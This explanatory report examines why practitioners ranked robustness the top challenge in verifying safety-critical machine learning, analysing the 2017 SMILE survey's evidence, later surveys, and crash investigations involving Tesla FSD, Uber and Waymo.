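# Robustness in the verification and validation of safety-critical machine learning: why it ranks first and why explicit solutions are few

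## What does robustness mean for a safety-critical system that uses machine learning?

Robustness is the degree to which a component functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions. Engineers have long been concerned with it, but it became harder to ensure when makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices adopted machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A car's camera system that learned to recognise animals from a large set of photographs will eventually encounter a dirty lens, a low sun or a stretch of road unlike any in the photographs, and a wrong answer can injure someone.

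*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reported that practitioners in safety-critical industries rated robustness the most important challenge in verifying and validating machine learning components, and that how to tackle it remained an open question. The paper draws on a literature review, a series of workshops and a survey. It came out of SMILE, a research project of Volvo and other Swedish companies with the research institute RISE.

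### Safe enough, and how engineers show it

A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people or do serious damage. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists anti-lock brakes, ventilators, train controls and reactor shutdown systems as examples. None of these is perfectly safe. The report defines risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and a system counts as safe if its risk is below what society tolerates for that use. The tolerated level can be very low. At the 2022 rate for commercial jets, a person who flew every day would go roughly 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

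Standards use the size of a risk to set the level of rigour required, called the safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels. Traffic lights might need SIL 1, the lowest, and an airliner's electronic flight controls SIL 4. A higher level usually means more redundancy, more testing and tighter limits on the design. Cars have their own scale, from A to D, which combines how often a hazardous situation arises, how well a driver could control it and how bad the outcome could be. Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)* defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions satisfactorily "under all the stated conditions" within a stated period, so someone has to state those conditions. For a vehicle, they are called the operational design domain, which is the range of places, weather, light, speeds and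 traffic in which the system is meant to work.

Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation is checking that it does what its users and surroundings need, including whether the requirements were right. Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* repeats two questions the computer scientist Barry Boehm used to distinguish them: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" Suppose an animal detector is required to "detect a deer at 80 metres in daylight". A detector that does this on a test track passes verification, but it fails validation if the drivers who buy the car meet most of their deer at dusk.

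Researchers who work on neural networks often use "verification" more narrowly. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) uses the word only for techniques that come with a provable guarantee, and treats testing separately. An engineer who asks for verification and a researcher who offers it may therefore mean different things.

All the evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* also ties the argument to "a given operating environment", so a safety case for a car in Spain does not automatically apply to the same car in Norway.

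### Why nobody can read what a network will do

Deep neural networks are the learned components that worry safety engineers most. Such a network turns an image into a list of numbers and passes the list through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Huang and colleagues give a toy example with two inputs, 0 and 1, and a first layer of three units. The weights on the second input are 1, −2 and 1, so the sums are 1, −2 and 1, and the units pass on 1, 0 and 1. In a network that sorts images into classes, the last layer has one unit per class, and the network chooses the class whose unit produces the largest number.

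To train a network, engineers collect images, label each one ("deer", "no animal"), and choose a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the network's answers are. An algorithm then adjusts the network's millions or billions of weights to reduce the loss. Nobody writes a rule about legs or antlers. The code that runs the finished network consists of multiplications and additions, and it is much the same for a deer detector as for a tumour detector. The weights are what make it a deer detector. A reviewer who reads the code line by line, as car makers do with conventional safety software, therefore learns almost nothing about when the network will fail. And, as the National Academies point out, even a network with zero loss on its training images may err on new ones.

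### The animal detector and its four outcomes

Borg and colleagues found that "robustness" came up in most of their workshop discussions but remained hard to define, often meaning little more than "something you can trust". To give everyone a shared understanding of the term, they used a simple example in which a vehicle carries a camera and a network decides whether an animal is present in each image. Four outcomes are possible.

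| | The detector reports an animal | The detector reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **An animal is there** | True positive: the vehicle can brake | False negative (a miss): the vehicle may hit the animal |
| **No animal is there** | False positive (a false alarm): the vehicle may brake hard for nothing, and the car behind may run into it | True negative: the vehicle drives on |

Both errors can hurt people, so the engineers can't simply have the vehicle brake at every shadow to avoid misses. Detectors of this kind typically attach a confidence score to each finding, and the engineers pick a threshold above which the vehicle reacts. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. In a sharp picture, the deer scores far above the bush beside it, so a threshold can separate them. At dusk, the two scores may become too close for any threshold to separate. The workshop participants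 wanted a detector that avoids both errors despite poor images, dusk, rain or sun glare.

This requires very low error rates. A detector that raises a false alarm on one animal-free image in 10,000 would be right 99.99% of the time on an empty road. But with a camera that delivers ten images a second, it would trigger emergency braking about every 17 minutes.

### Robustness, reliability and safety

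The definition of robustness at the start of this section follows the one Borg and colleagues adopted from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. They also define two related terms. Reliability is the chance that a component will work without failing for a given time in stated surroundings. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to people's health.

Reliability depends on how often each kind of input turns up. A network that has stopped learning gives the same answer to the same image every time, so its errors are not chance breakdowns like those of a worn relay. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, therefore defines its probability of failure as the sum of the probabilities of meeting each input it gets wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the animal detector errs on 0.1% of daylight images and 20% of dusk images.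 If dusk makes up 1% of the driving, the failure rate is 0.3%. If winter raises the share of dusk to 20%, the rate climbs to about 4.1%, even though the network has not changed. The 0.3% figure was correct for the summer, but it concealed the detector's lack of robustness to poor light.

Safety is a property of the whole vehicle and how it is used. Pai's example is an aircraft braking system in which a network looks for no-entry signs during taxiing and warns the crew. The network has to confirm a sign over twelve consecutive images, and the pilots are watching for signs anyway, so the safety assessment rates the loss of the warning as minor. A safe system can therefore contain a fairly fragile component. A robust component also does not guarantee a safe system, since a car with worn-out brakes is unsafe however well it detects animals.

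The aviation software standard DO-178C defines robustness much as the IEEE does, as correct operation despite abnormal inputs and conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, equates robustness with generalisability, the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, and extends it to uses that nobody anticipated. This is much harder to achieve than handling a list of abnormal inputs. Borg and colleagues suspected that people in industry meant different things by the word, regardless of any formal definition, and called for a study to find out what.

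### Four things the word covers

Natural variation is the most familiar kind of change. The road and the animal are the same, but it is raining, or the sun has dropped below the visor. The camera works as designed, but the scene is harder to see.

Sensor faults are equipment failures. Damage to a camera can cause pixelation, blur and noise, according to *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025). Industrial sensors also drift slowly from the true value or fall out of sync with one another. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) groups these problems with other non-malicious disturbances. The phrase "invalid inputs" in the IEEE definition fits these cases best.

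Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. SMILE included both car and truck makers, who asked how far images taken from a car could be used to train a detector for a truck, whose camera sits higher. Even a sharp, sunny image from a truck's cab may be unlike the training data if all of that data came from cars.

Papers use the term "distribution shift" differently. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards under the EU's AI Act, uses it as another name for natural robustness problems, whereas *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) allows that an attacker can also cause a shift. Separating the shift from its causes removes the confusion. The shift is a difference between two sets of data, and rain, a cracked lens, an attacker or a move to another country can each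 cause it.

The remaining sense of robustness is resistance to deliberate attack. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often very slightly, to make a model err. In a well-known case, AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, labeled a photograph of a school bus an ostrich after someone added a pattern too faint to see. This is possible because an image has so many pixels that tiny changes to each, all chosen to make the error more likely, add up to a large change in the network's output. Much of the mathematical work on robustness developed around such attacks and studies local robustness, the property that a model's output stays correct for every input within a set distance of one given input.

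Whether robustness includes resistance to attacks is a matter of convention. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written for a group of aviation, rail and car companies, counts malicious changes among the disturbances that a robust model must withstand. NIST classifies adversarial examples under security. The SMILE survey listed adversarial attacks separately from robustness, so the engineers who ranked robustness first were presumably thinking more of weather, worn equipment and unfamiliar roads than of deliberate attacks.

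### Strong on one, weak on another

A model that withstands one of these disturbances may fail under another. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors that look for missing people in drone photographs, using pictures with artificial rain, smoke, dust and darkness added. It measured recall, the share of people present that a detector finds. On one of the two image sets, the detectors lost at most 11% of their recall in rain. They lost all of it in the darkest setting, which left about 1/22 of the light and which the paper compares to dim dusk.

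Heavy rain and dim light have no common scale, so the comparison cannot show that darkness is generally the worse hazard. The effects were also synthetic, but the detectors performed similarly poorly on 300 real night photographs, finding 2 of 759 people. Even disturbances that look alike can affect a detector differently. Artificial smoke and artificial dust reduced image contrast almost equally, yet one detector had a recall of 0.39 in the smoke and 0.06 in the dust. When a detector misses someone, its output is the same as for an empty hillside.

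Driving data show a similar unevenness. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes only and tested them in fog, rain, snow and at night. Performance fell by up to 62.9% at night, and it fell more for buses than for cars. The bus result calls for caution because the night set contained only 57 buses. All the bad-weather pictures also came from a different collection than the training pictures, so part of the drop may reflect different cameras and streets. The test therefore mixes natural variation with distribution shift, and a car on the road would also meet the two together.

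A network's confidence often does not fall along with its accuracy, though it would help if it did. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) cites benchmarks on which models trained on clean images lost more than half their accuracy under natural disturbances and frequently remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

Improving one kind of robustness can also weaken another. Including altered images in a network's training can harden it against attack but make it less robust to distribution shift, a result from earlier work that *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) examines. Vinaykumar and Kamasani similarly trained their detectors further on moderately dark pictures. Recall at the darkest setting rose from zero to between 0.06 and 0.19, but the gain did not carry over to the real night photographs. The detectors also performed worse under other conditions,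 to a degree that depended on their type.

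## How strong is the evidence that practitioners rank robustness first?

The ranking rests on one online survey of 49 people. Borg and colleagues ran it from 1 July to 31 August 2017 to compare practitioners' views with what they had found in the research literature. Robustness ranked first, but the sample was small and self-selected, and the size of the lead is uncertain from the published figures.

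### The 49 respondents

Borg and colleagues aimed their survey at software and systems engineers in safety-critical work, including testers, developers, safety engineers and managers. They used convenience sampling, recruiting people who were easy to reach, by inviting SMILE's wider network and advertising in LinkedIn groups about safety-critical systems. Nobody knows how many people saw the advertisements, so the response rate cannot be calculated.

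Thirty-eight of the 49 respondents worked mainly in Europe and seven in North America. The paper is about the car industry, but only 20 respondents worked in it. Another 14 worked in aerospace, five in railways, five in the process industry and three for government or the military. System architects were the largest group, with 17 people, ahead of ten product developers and seven managers.

Eight respondents had no knowledge of machine learning, 25 knew the basic concepts and practical concerns, and 16 could build something with it, alone or with guidance. Nobody claimed to be an expert. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared for a future in which verifying safety-critical machine learning is commonplace. The survey therefore reflects the views of safety engineers, and machine learning specialists might have answered differently.

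### Ratings of seven challenges

Respondents rated the importance of each of seven challenges on a five-point scale from "not at all" (1) to "extremely" important (5). The ranking comes from comparing these ratings. Respondents did not order the challenges themselves, and they could give all seven the top rating.

| Challenge | What it covers | People who rated it | Median rating | Most common rating |
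|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Operation despite invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions | 42 | 5 | 5 |
| Systems engineering | Combining learned and conventional components | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| Requirements specification | Stating what the system should learn to do | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| Test specification | Designing test cases for learned components | 39 | 4 | 5 |
| Transparency | Problems that arise because nobody can see how a network reaches its output | 38 | 4 | 5 |
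| State-space explosion | The enormous number of possible inputs | 37 | 4 | 5 |
| Adversarial attacks | Deliberate attacks, for example with adversarial examples | 38 | 4 | 4 |

Twenty-nine of the 49 respondents (59%) called robustness extremely important. Excluding the seven who gave it no rating or answered "I don't know", the share is 29 of 42 (69%). Robustness had a median rating of 5, compared with 4 for every other challenge. Adversarial attacks seemed slightly less urgent than the rest, although Borg and colleagues call the difference minor.

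The other challenges were not far behind robustness. For five of the six, "extremely important" was also the most common answer. The respondents thought nearly everything on the list was a big problem, so robustness ranking first does not mean they considered the others minor.

### Could the lead be chance?

If the 49 were a random sample of safety engineers, the true share would probably lie between 45% and 73%. This range uses the usual 95% margin of error for a share p among n people, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 14 percentage points when p = 0.59 and n = 49. If we count only the 42 who gave a rating, the share is 29 of 42 and the range is about 55% to 83%.

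Larger samples are possible in neighbouring professions. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports on an anonymous online survey, conducted in spring 2019, of 110 people who worked on autonomous systems or model-based software. A sample of that size would reduce the margin of error on the 59% figure to about nine percentage points.

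The evidence for the ranking depends on the gap between robustness and the runner-up, but Borg and colleagues give no counts for the other challenges. They show the distributions only as very small bar charts, so readers cannot calculate average ratings, compare car engineers with aerospace engineers or test whether the gap is statistically significant.

The medians do limit how many top ratings the other challenges could have received. At most 41 people rated any one of them. If 21 of those 41 had chosen the top rating, the median would have been 5 rather than 4. So each of the other challenges received at most 20 top ratings, and robustness led by at least nine.

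The same people rated every challenge, so whether a lead of nine could be luck depends on how many of them gave both robustness and the runner-up the top rating. Suppose the runner-up had exactly 20 top ratings. If all 20 of those people also gave robustness the top rating, then nine people rated robustness higher and nobody rated the runner-up higher. Chance would produce a split that one-sided about once in 250 tries, as often as nine coin tosses all land the same way. If only four people gave both the top rating, the split would be 25 to 16, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The published figures are consistent with either case.

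### Familiar words and willing respondents

None of these calculations covers errors that a bigger sample wouldn't fix. Borg and colleagues say they will discuss the main threats to the study's validity, but the paper includes no such discussion, so readers have to work out the threats themselves.

The wording of the categories may partly explain the ranking. Robustness covers problems as different as rain and broken sensors, and any engineer who has designed brakes or flight controls has dealt with problems of this kind. "State-space explosion" is jargon, and 12 people gave it no rating, compared with seven for robustness. People tend to rate a broad, familiar category as more important than a narrow, technical one, even if both problems are equally serious.

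In the survey by Borg and colleagues, respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to rate transparency and state-space explosion as more important. The rank correlations were 0.61 and 0.54, on a scale where 0 means two sets of answers are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Borg and colleagues concluded that these two challenges are particularly hard for non-experts to grasp. If they are right, a panel with more machine learning experience might have rated both higher, narrowing or ending robustness's lead.

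The ratings of state-space explosion and transparency also had a correlation of 0.91, so people who rated one highly almost always rated the other highly. Borg and colleagues take this as a sign that the two problems are closely connected in large networks. That is plausible, but the correlation could be just as high if many respondents could not tell the two categories apart. Requirements specification and test specification had a correlation of 0.71, which is less surprising because a tester needs a requirement to test against. The respondents may have had closer to five distinct concerns in mind than seven, which would make robustness's first place less meaningful. The overlap doesn't explain robustness's lead, however, because a high rating for one category took nothing away from another, so similar categories did not split support as they can in a vote.

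Self-selection is harder to assess. People who answer a voluntary survey about machine learning and safety probably care about the subject more than their colleagues do. Some respondents also came from a network around a project whose workshops had discussed robustness at length, so the survey is not fully independent of those workshops.

Opinions differed even within this group. Borg and colleagues asked for comments on their finding that published solutions mostly addressed transparency and state-space explosion, and sixteen people replied. Eight had expected something else, and the challenges that respondents named as more important included robustness, requirements, uncertain sensor data and the knowledge gap between industry and regulators. Seven agreed with the finding, arguing that state-space explosion is the most pressing challenge because a system on a road or railway can face a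 huge range of situations. One car-industry architect countered that any self-driving system will have to stay within "guard rails" anyway.

The evidence also dates from 2017, when most of these organisations were preparing for machine learning more than using it. Respondents who considered their organisation well prepared tended to rate systems engineering as more important (0.57). Borg and colleagues suggest that organisations with more experience stop worrying about specific issues and concentrate on fitting the technology into their systems and processes. If so, robustness could lose its top ranking as an industry matures, even if nobody has solved it.

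The survey supports the modest claim that, in 2017, a few dozen mostly European engineers in safety-critical industries called robustness extremely important more often than any of six other challenges.

### Surveys and interviews since 2017

Later researchers asked different people different questions, so their results cannot simply confirm or overturn the ranking. *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people with experience of software that contains machine learning, recruited through LinkedIn, Reddit, mailing lists and word of mouth. Eighty-five people agreed to take part, but only 33 finished the questionnaire, and 30 of those qualified. The survey was not limited to safety-critical work, and many respondents built health, education or finance applications.

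The survey by Abdelkader and colleagues does not rank robustness. They use the word as the name for the whole problem, so it was not one of the options. Respondents picked the five challenges they most commonly faced with models in use. Nineteen chose silent failure, in which a model gives a wrong answer without any error or warning. Seventeen chose data unlike the training data, 17 chose lack of transparency, 15 chose unpredictable output and nine chose adversarial attacks.

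Their list separates some of the things SMILE combined. Seventeen people chose unfamiliar data, but only four chose input validation, which means checking inputs for defects such as a wrong image format. The IEEE definition of robustness covers both. If the engineers in the SMILE survey had the same priorities, they rated robustness highly because it covers "stressful environmental conditions", and "invalid inputs" contributed little to the rating.

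Abdelkader and colleagues also asked respondents to rate how strongly they agreed that a model in use should have certain safeguards, and the answers show how much the format of a question matters. Only nine of the 30 had put adversarial attacks among their five main challenges, yet 23 agreed that checking inputs for security violations was crucial. Nine had chosen monitoring qualities such as fairness and bias, and 25 agreed that it was essential. People readily agree that something is important when they don't have to choose it over something else. SMILE used a similar rating scale, and a question that forced respondents to choose might have produced a clearer winner or a different one.

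In August and September 2025, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, asked 22 people which properties of machine learning models they usually test or should test. The respondents came from a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial organisation, and gave 128 answers in their own words. Accuracy made up about 19% of the answers, followed by inference quality, response time and bias at about 6% each. Robustness was not among the four most common answers.

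This doesn't contradict the SMILE survey, because a team can worry about robustness and still spend its time measuring accuracy, which takes only labelled images and a count of the errors. Lewis and colleagues consider the neglect of robustness in testing a problem, and they add that model developers often never learn what the rest of the system requires. Their result is a reason not to infer what companies do from what practitioners say is important.

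*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) reports the largest of the recent surveys, with 143 responses. Researchers and practitioners from around the world rated 43 proposed requirements for auditing the robustness of AI systems. The survey team found some of the people they invited by searching GitHub, a code-sharing site, for projects related to robustness. Because the survey included people who already work on robustness and asked only about that subject, its results cannot show whether practitioners consider robustness more important than, say, transparency.

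*Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) is the study closest to SMILE in location and industry. It examines how the requirements for a car's perception system change during development, and what happens when the documents and tests are not updated to match. Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each between March and June 2025. The interviewees worked at companies such as Volvo, Scania, Polestar and the driving-software developer Zenseact, and one was at RISE, the institute that had taken part in SMILE.

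Saeeda and Abraham identified 11 changing requirements that concern a system's quality rather than its functions. They list "reliability and robustness" as a single entry, alongside safety, cybersecurity, transparency, scalability and others. They describe developers postponing stress tests and performance gaps building up in untested situations, a problem that gets worse as cars enter new surroundings.

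Saeeda and Abraham's study did not rank the 11 requirements. One interviewee, an associate professor, did volunteer an order of priority and said "robustness, reliability, those are super important", even in a system that runs very slowly. This fits the SMILE result, but it is only one academic's view. Saeeda and Abraham also report that interviewees universally regarded safety as one of the most critical aspects. Safety was not among SMILE's seven challenges, and if it had been, some respondents might well have put it above robustness.

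### Lists drawn up by experts

Groups of experts have also compiled lists of challenges, most of them unranked. Borg and colleagues describe a US Air Force project that held three workshops, one each for industry, universities and government agencies. The project identified four enduring problems in certifying autonomous systems: state-space explosion, unpredictable environments, emergent behaviour, and communication between people and machines. Borg and colleagues regard "unpredictable environments" as the counterpart of robustness. They also cite a NASA report on adaptive aircraft systems that identified writing a complete set of requirements as the hardest challenge.

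Another analysis from industry ranks robustness joint first, alongside requirements. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae of DENSO, a Japanese car parts maker, concluded that machine learning models lack requirements specifications, design specifications, interpretability and robustness. They based this on their own analysis and did not survey anyone. They then went through SQuARE, an established software quality standard, to see where these gaps cause trouble. The lack of requirements specifications and the lack of robustness had the greatest impact.

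The agreement with SMILE is weaker than it looks because the two papers use "robustness" in slightly different senses. Kuwajima and colleagues explain robustness mainly through adversarial examples and suggest measuring it by how far an input can change before the model errs. SMILE listed adversarial attacks as a challenge separate from robustness.

The French white paper on certified systems also lists seven challenges, and robustness is the sixth. Delseny and colleagues numbered the challenges by the stage of development at which each mainly arises, from the first safety assessment to the final verification, so the order doesn't reflect importance. They call robustness "one of the major stakes of certification" but don't place it above the other six.

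Their list also shows how much a ranking depends on how its categories are defined. The detection of inputs from outside a model's intended domain appears partly under resilience, a system's ability to keep operating after a fault. Whether the training data represent the operating conditions is a separate challenge, called data quality and representativeness. A SMILE respondent who worried about either problem could reasonably have expressed that worry by rating robustness highly. The French categories would have split the same worries among three headings.

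The National Academies' 2025 report divides the subject in a similar way, naming four qualities of machine learning components that need research: robustness, measuring uncertainty, tracing errors to their causes, and recognising inputs outside a component's competence. Robustness also appears in one of the report's ten research gaps, together with reliability and resilience. The report does not order either list by importance.

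The report defines robustness more narrowly than SMILE does, covering only "a known range of perturbations or disturbances in the input". An unknown disease on an X-ray image, for example, falls under competence. Yet one of the report's five main findings is that current components cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions, and that engineers must redesign them to maintain verified accuracy throughout the intended domain. This finding largely describes robustness under the IEEE definition, though it doesn't use the word.

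## Why does robustness worry safety engineers so much?

The SMILE survey asked people how important robustness was, but not why. The closest answer comes from the project's six workshops, where engineers from the Swedish car industry discussed how to use neural networks safely. But participants talked more about what makes robustness hard to achieve than about why it matters. The rest of the explanation is inferred from how networks fail and from official investigations of failures on the road.

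### What the workshop participants said

*SMILE*, the project's public report (Englund, Borg and Duran, 2017), describes the workshops as a mix of outside talks, findings from the research literature and discussions of what the companies needed. The project also held a joint workshop for 30 people from 13 organisations with ESPLANADE, a Swedish project on safety methods for self-driving vehicles.

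The participants' technical worries about robustness began with the design of the networks. According to Borg and colleagues, designers typically start from a well-known network and adjust it by trial and error until it suits the problem. The participants saw these problem-specific designs as one reason robust systems are hard to engineer. They presumably meant that experience with one network carries over poorly to the next, although the paper does not state this explicitly.

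Participants agreed that no network can be robust without careful selection of its training data. The images have to suit the task and the surroundings in which the vehicle will drive. The camera's position, orientation and aperture matter, as do the country and even the city where the pictures were taken. Truck makers could use images taken from cars or collect their own to take advantage of the truck's higher view. The workshops did not settle which was better.

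Artificial images could supplement the real ones, but nobody knew the best mix. In one possible sequence that Borg and colleagues describe, engineers would train the network first on scenes from a driving simulator, then on a public collection of street images, and finally on images from the region where the vehicle will operate. The participants wanted a way to measure how closely the training data match those surroundings. Without one, engineers can't tell which conditions the network has yet to learn.

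The animal detector example does not explain why engineers should worry more about errors in rain or glare than about errors in general, because a miss or a false alarm has the same consequences when visibility is good. Borg and colleagues nevertheless considered the example enough to explain why robustness matters.

### Errors that come together

The most likely explanation is that harsh conditions cause many errors in a row. A detector that misses a deer in one image out of a thousand, at random, does little harm, because the camera delivers another image a tenth of a second later. But fog lasts much longer than that, so a detector that misses the deer in one foggy image will probably miss it in the next 30 as well, and by then the car may have reached the deer.

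Average accuracy doesn't show this difference. Suppose two detectors have the same accuracy, each missing the deer in 1,000 images a year. One detector's misses are scattered across the year, so its car still brakes for every deer, at worst a moment late. The other's misses all fall on a few foggy mornings, when its car may not brake at all.

The workshop participants asked whether they could treat a network's wrong answers as hardware failures, for which ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, sets target values. Engineers often treat breakdowns of electronic parts as independent chance events, so they can install a second part and count on the two rarely failing at the same moment. But fog affects two cameras of the same kind at once, so the pair offers much less protection than engineers would expect from their separate error rates. A different kind of sensor helps more, and the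 National Academies give the example of adding radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to ordinary cameras.

The driver is usually the last backup. Borg and colleagues pointed out that the safety argument for the automated features then on sale relied on a person taking over in a critical situation. But a low sun that blinds the camera also dazzles the driver, and darkness hides a deer from both. Rain and snow lengthen the braking distance, so the car needs an earlier warning in conditions where the detector is likely to give a later one.

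Borg and colleagues do not report that any participant made this argument in full, but they describe a paper by Varshney that prompted some of the project's most interesting discussions. Structural engineers design a bridge to carry more than its actual load, and Varshney suggested that one counterpart in machine learning is to look at a classifier's maximum error instead of its average error. An engineer used to working this way would naturally ask first about difficult conditions, such as the foggy mornings.

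The argument has a limit. If a car is dangerous only in fog, its maker can bar the system from operating in fog or have it hand control to the driver. Either measure works only if the car detects in time that its perception has degraded.

### Glare, dust and the Tesla investigation

In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating four Tesla crashes in poor visibility. The cars were using Full Self-Driving (FSD), driver-assistance software that relies entirely on cameras and needs a driver's supervision. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added a function meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver.

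NHTSA had identified nine crashes by March 2026, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, including glare and airborne obscurants such as fog and dust, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. In additional crashes that NHTSA found through Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

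These crashes fit the argument about errors that occur together. The function that should have raised the alarm did not recognise the glare or dust that hid the vehicle ahead. The driver, who was supposed to catch whatever the software missed, was looking at the same road in the same conditions.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning function on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of processing camera signals eliminated the glare problem. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update to the warning function or which cars had it.

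On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and includes six more incidents. Land Line, a trucking magazine, says this step means the regulator has found enough to suggest a safety problem may be real and significant. It does not mean NHTSA has found the cars defective. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the analysis.

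If NHTSA's initial findings are correct, this is a failure of robustness in the strict sense, because the software stopped working correctly in stressful environmental conditions. Tesla's system design, which relied on cameras alone, and the drivers, who were responsible for watching the road, were also factors. The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because NHTSA did not publish how far FSD drove safely in poor visibility. There may also have been more crashes, because limitations in Tesla's data prevented a uniform search for them.

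### One challenge, or the result of the other six?

The Tesla crashes involve several of the challenges that the SMILE survey listed as alternatives. These challenges occur together because robustness concerns how the finished component behaves, and the other challenges make that behaviour harder to get right. Most of the others, such as requirements, test cases and transparency, concern what engineers write down, check and understand.

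State-space explosion leaves some combinations of conditions untested, such as a wet road, a low sun and a deer behind a fence. If nobody has specified how well the detector must work at dusk, testers have no reason to check it at dusk. When the network lacks transparency, engineers can't tell which features of an image it relies on, so they can't foresee that glare will wash those features out. Attackers can also supply bad inputs.

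Some survey respondents linked the challenges in similar ways. One automotive researcher wrote that state-space explosion hinders rigorous testing and makes transparency a problem, since engineers have to be able to analyse a safety-critical system. A developer argued that a larger range of inputs gives attackers more to exploit.

Still, solving the other problems would not automatically solve robustness. Engineers could write a precise requirement for fog, test the detector thoroughly and understand every unit in the network, and then find that a foggy image contains too little information to reveal the deer. They would know exactly how fragile the detector is without having made it more robust. Systems engineering is different because a good design can keep a vehicle safe despite a fragile network, as in Pai's example of the aircraft braking system. Robustness is therefore best understood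 as mainly an outcome that the other challenges threaten, with a difficult technical problem of its own at the centre.

Workshop participants often took robustness to mean "something you can trust". An engineer who reads it that way is rating something close to safety itself, which few safety engineers would call less than extremely important. This makes robustness's first place in the survey less surprising and less informative. The meaning shifted even within SMILE. Borg and colleagues adopted the IEEE definition, while Englund and colleagues concluded that making networks robust largely meant collecting and managing data.

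The breadth of the word "robustness" cannot fully explain its high ranking, because "systems engineering" is at least as broad and fewer respondents gave it the top rating. The Tesla investigation also shows that a lack of robustness in the narrow sense is a serious problem on real roads. The word's breadth probably inflated the ranking without creating the concern behind it.

### A pedestrian and a flood

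Whether an accident counts as a failure of robustness depends on how robustness is defined. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in the dark in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its account suggests that the cause was something other than a lack of robustness to darkness.

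The road was dry and had street lighting, and the driving system reported no sensor failure. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane, when she was walking into the car's path. Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

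The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to keep false alarms from triggering extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

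The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone throughout the trip, failed to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

Requirements specification and systems engineering are the two of SMILE's seven challenges that best fit this crash. Nobody had planned adequately for a pedestrian in the middle of the block, and a change of label erased what the sensors had already recorded. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, darkness was not the main obstacle. The crash is a robustness failure only in a broader sense, such as NIST's, which includes unanticipated situations.

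Even so, unreliable perception contributed indirectly. Uber delayed emergency braking because it did not trust the system to avoid false alarms, and this precaution made missed hazards more dangerous. The NTSB also described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. This adds to the worry about harsh conditions, because drivers may stop watching a car that performs well on ordinary days and then be unprepared in fog.

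In a more recent case, on 20 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away, but that it was empty and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the driving system in 3,791 vehicles.

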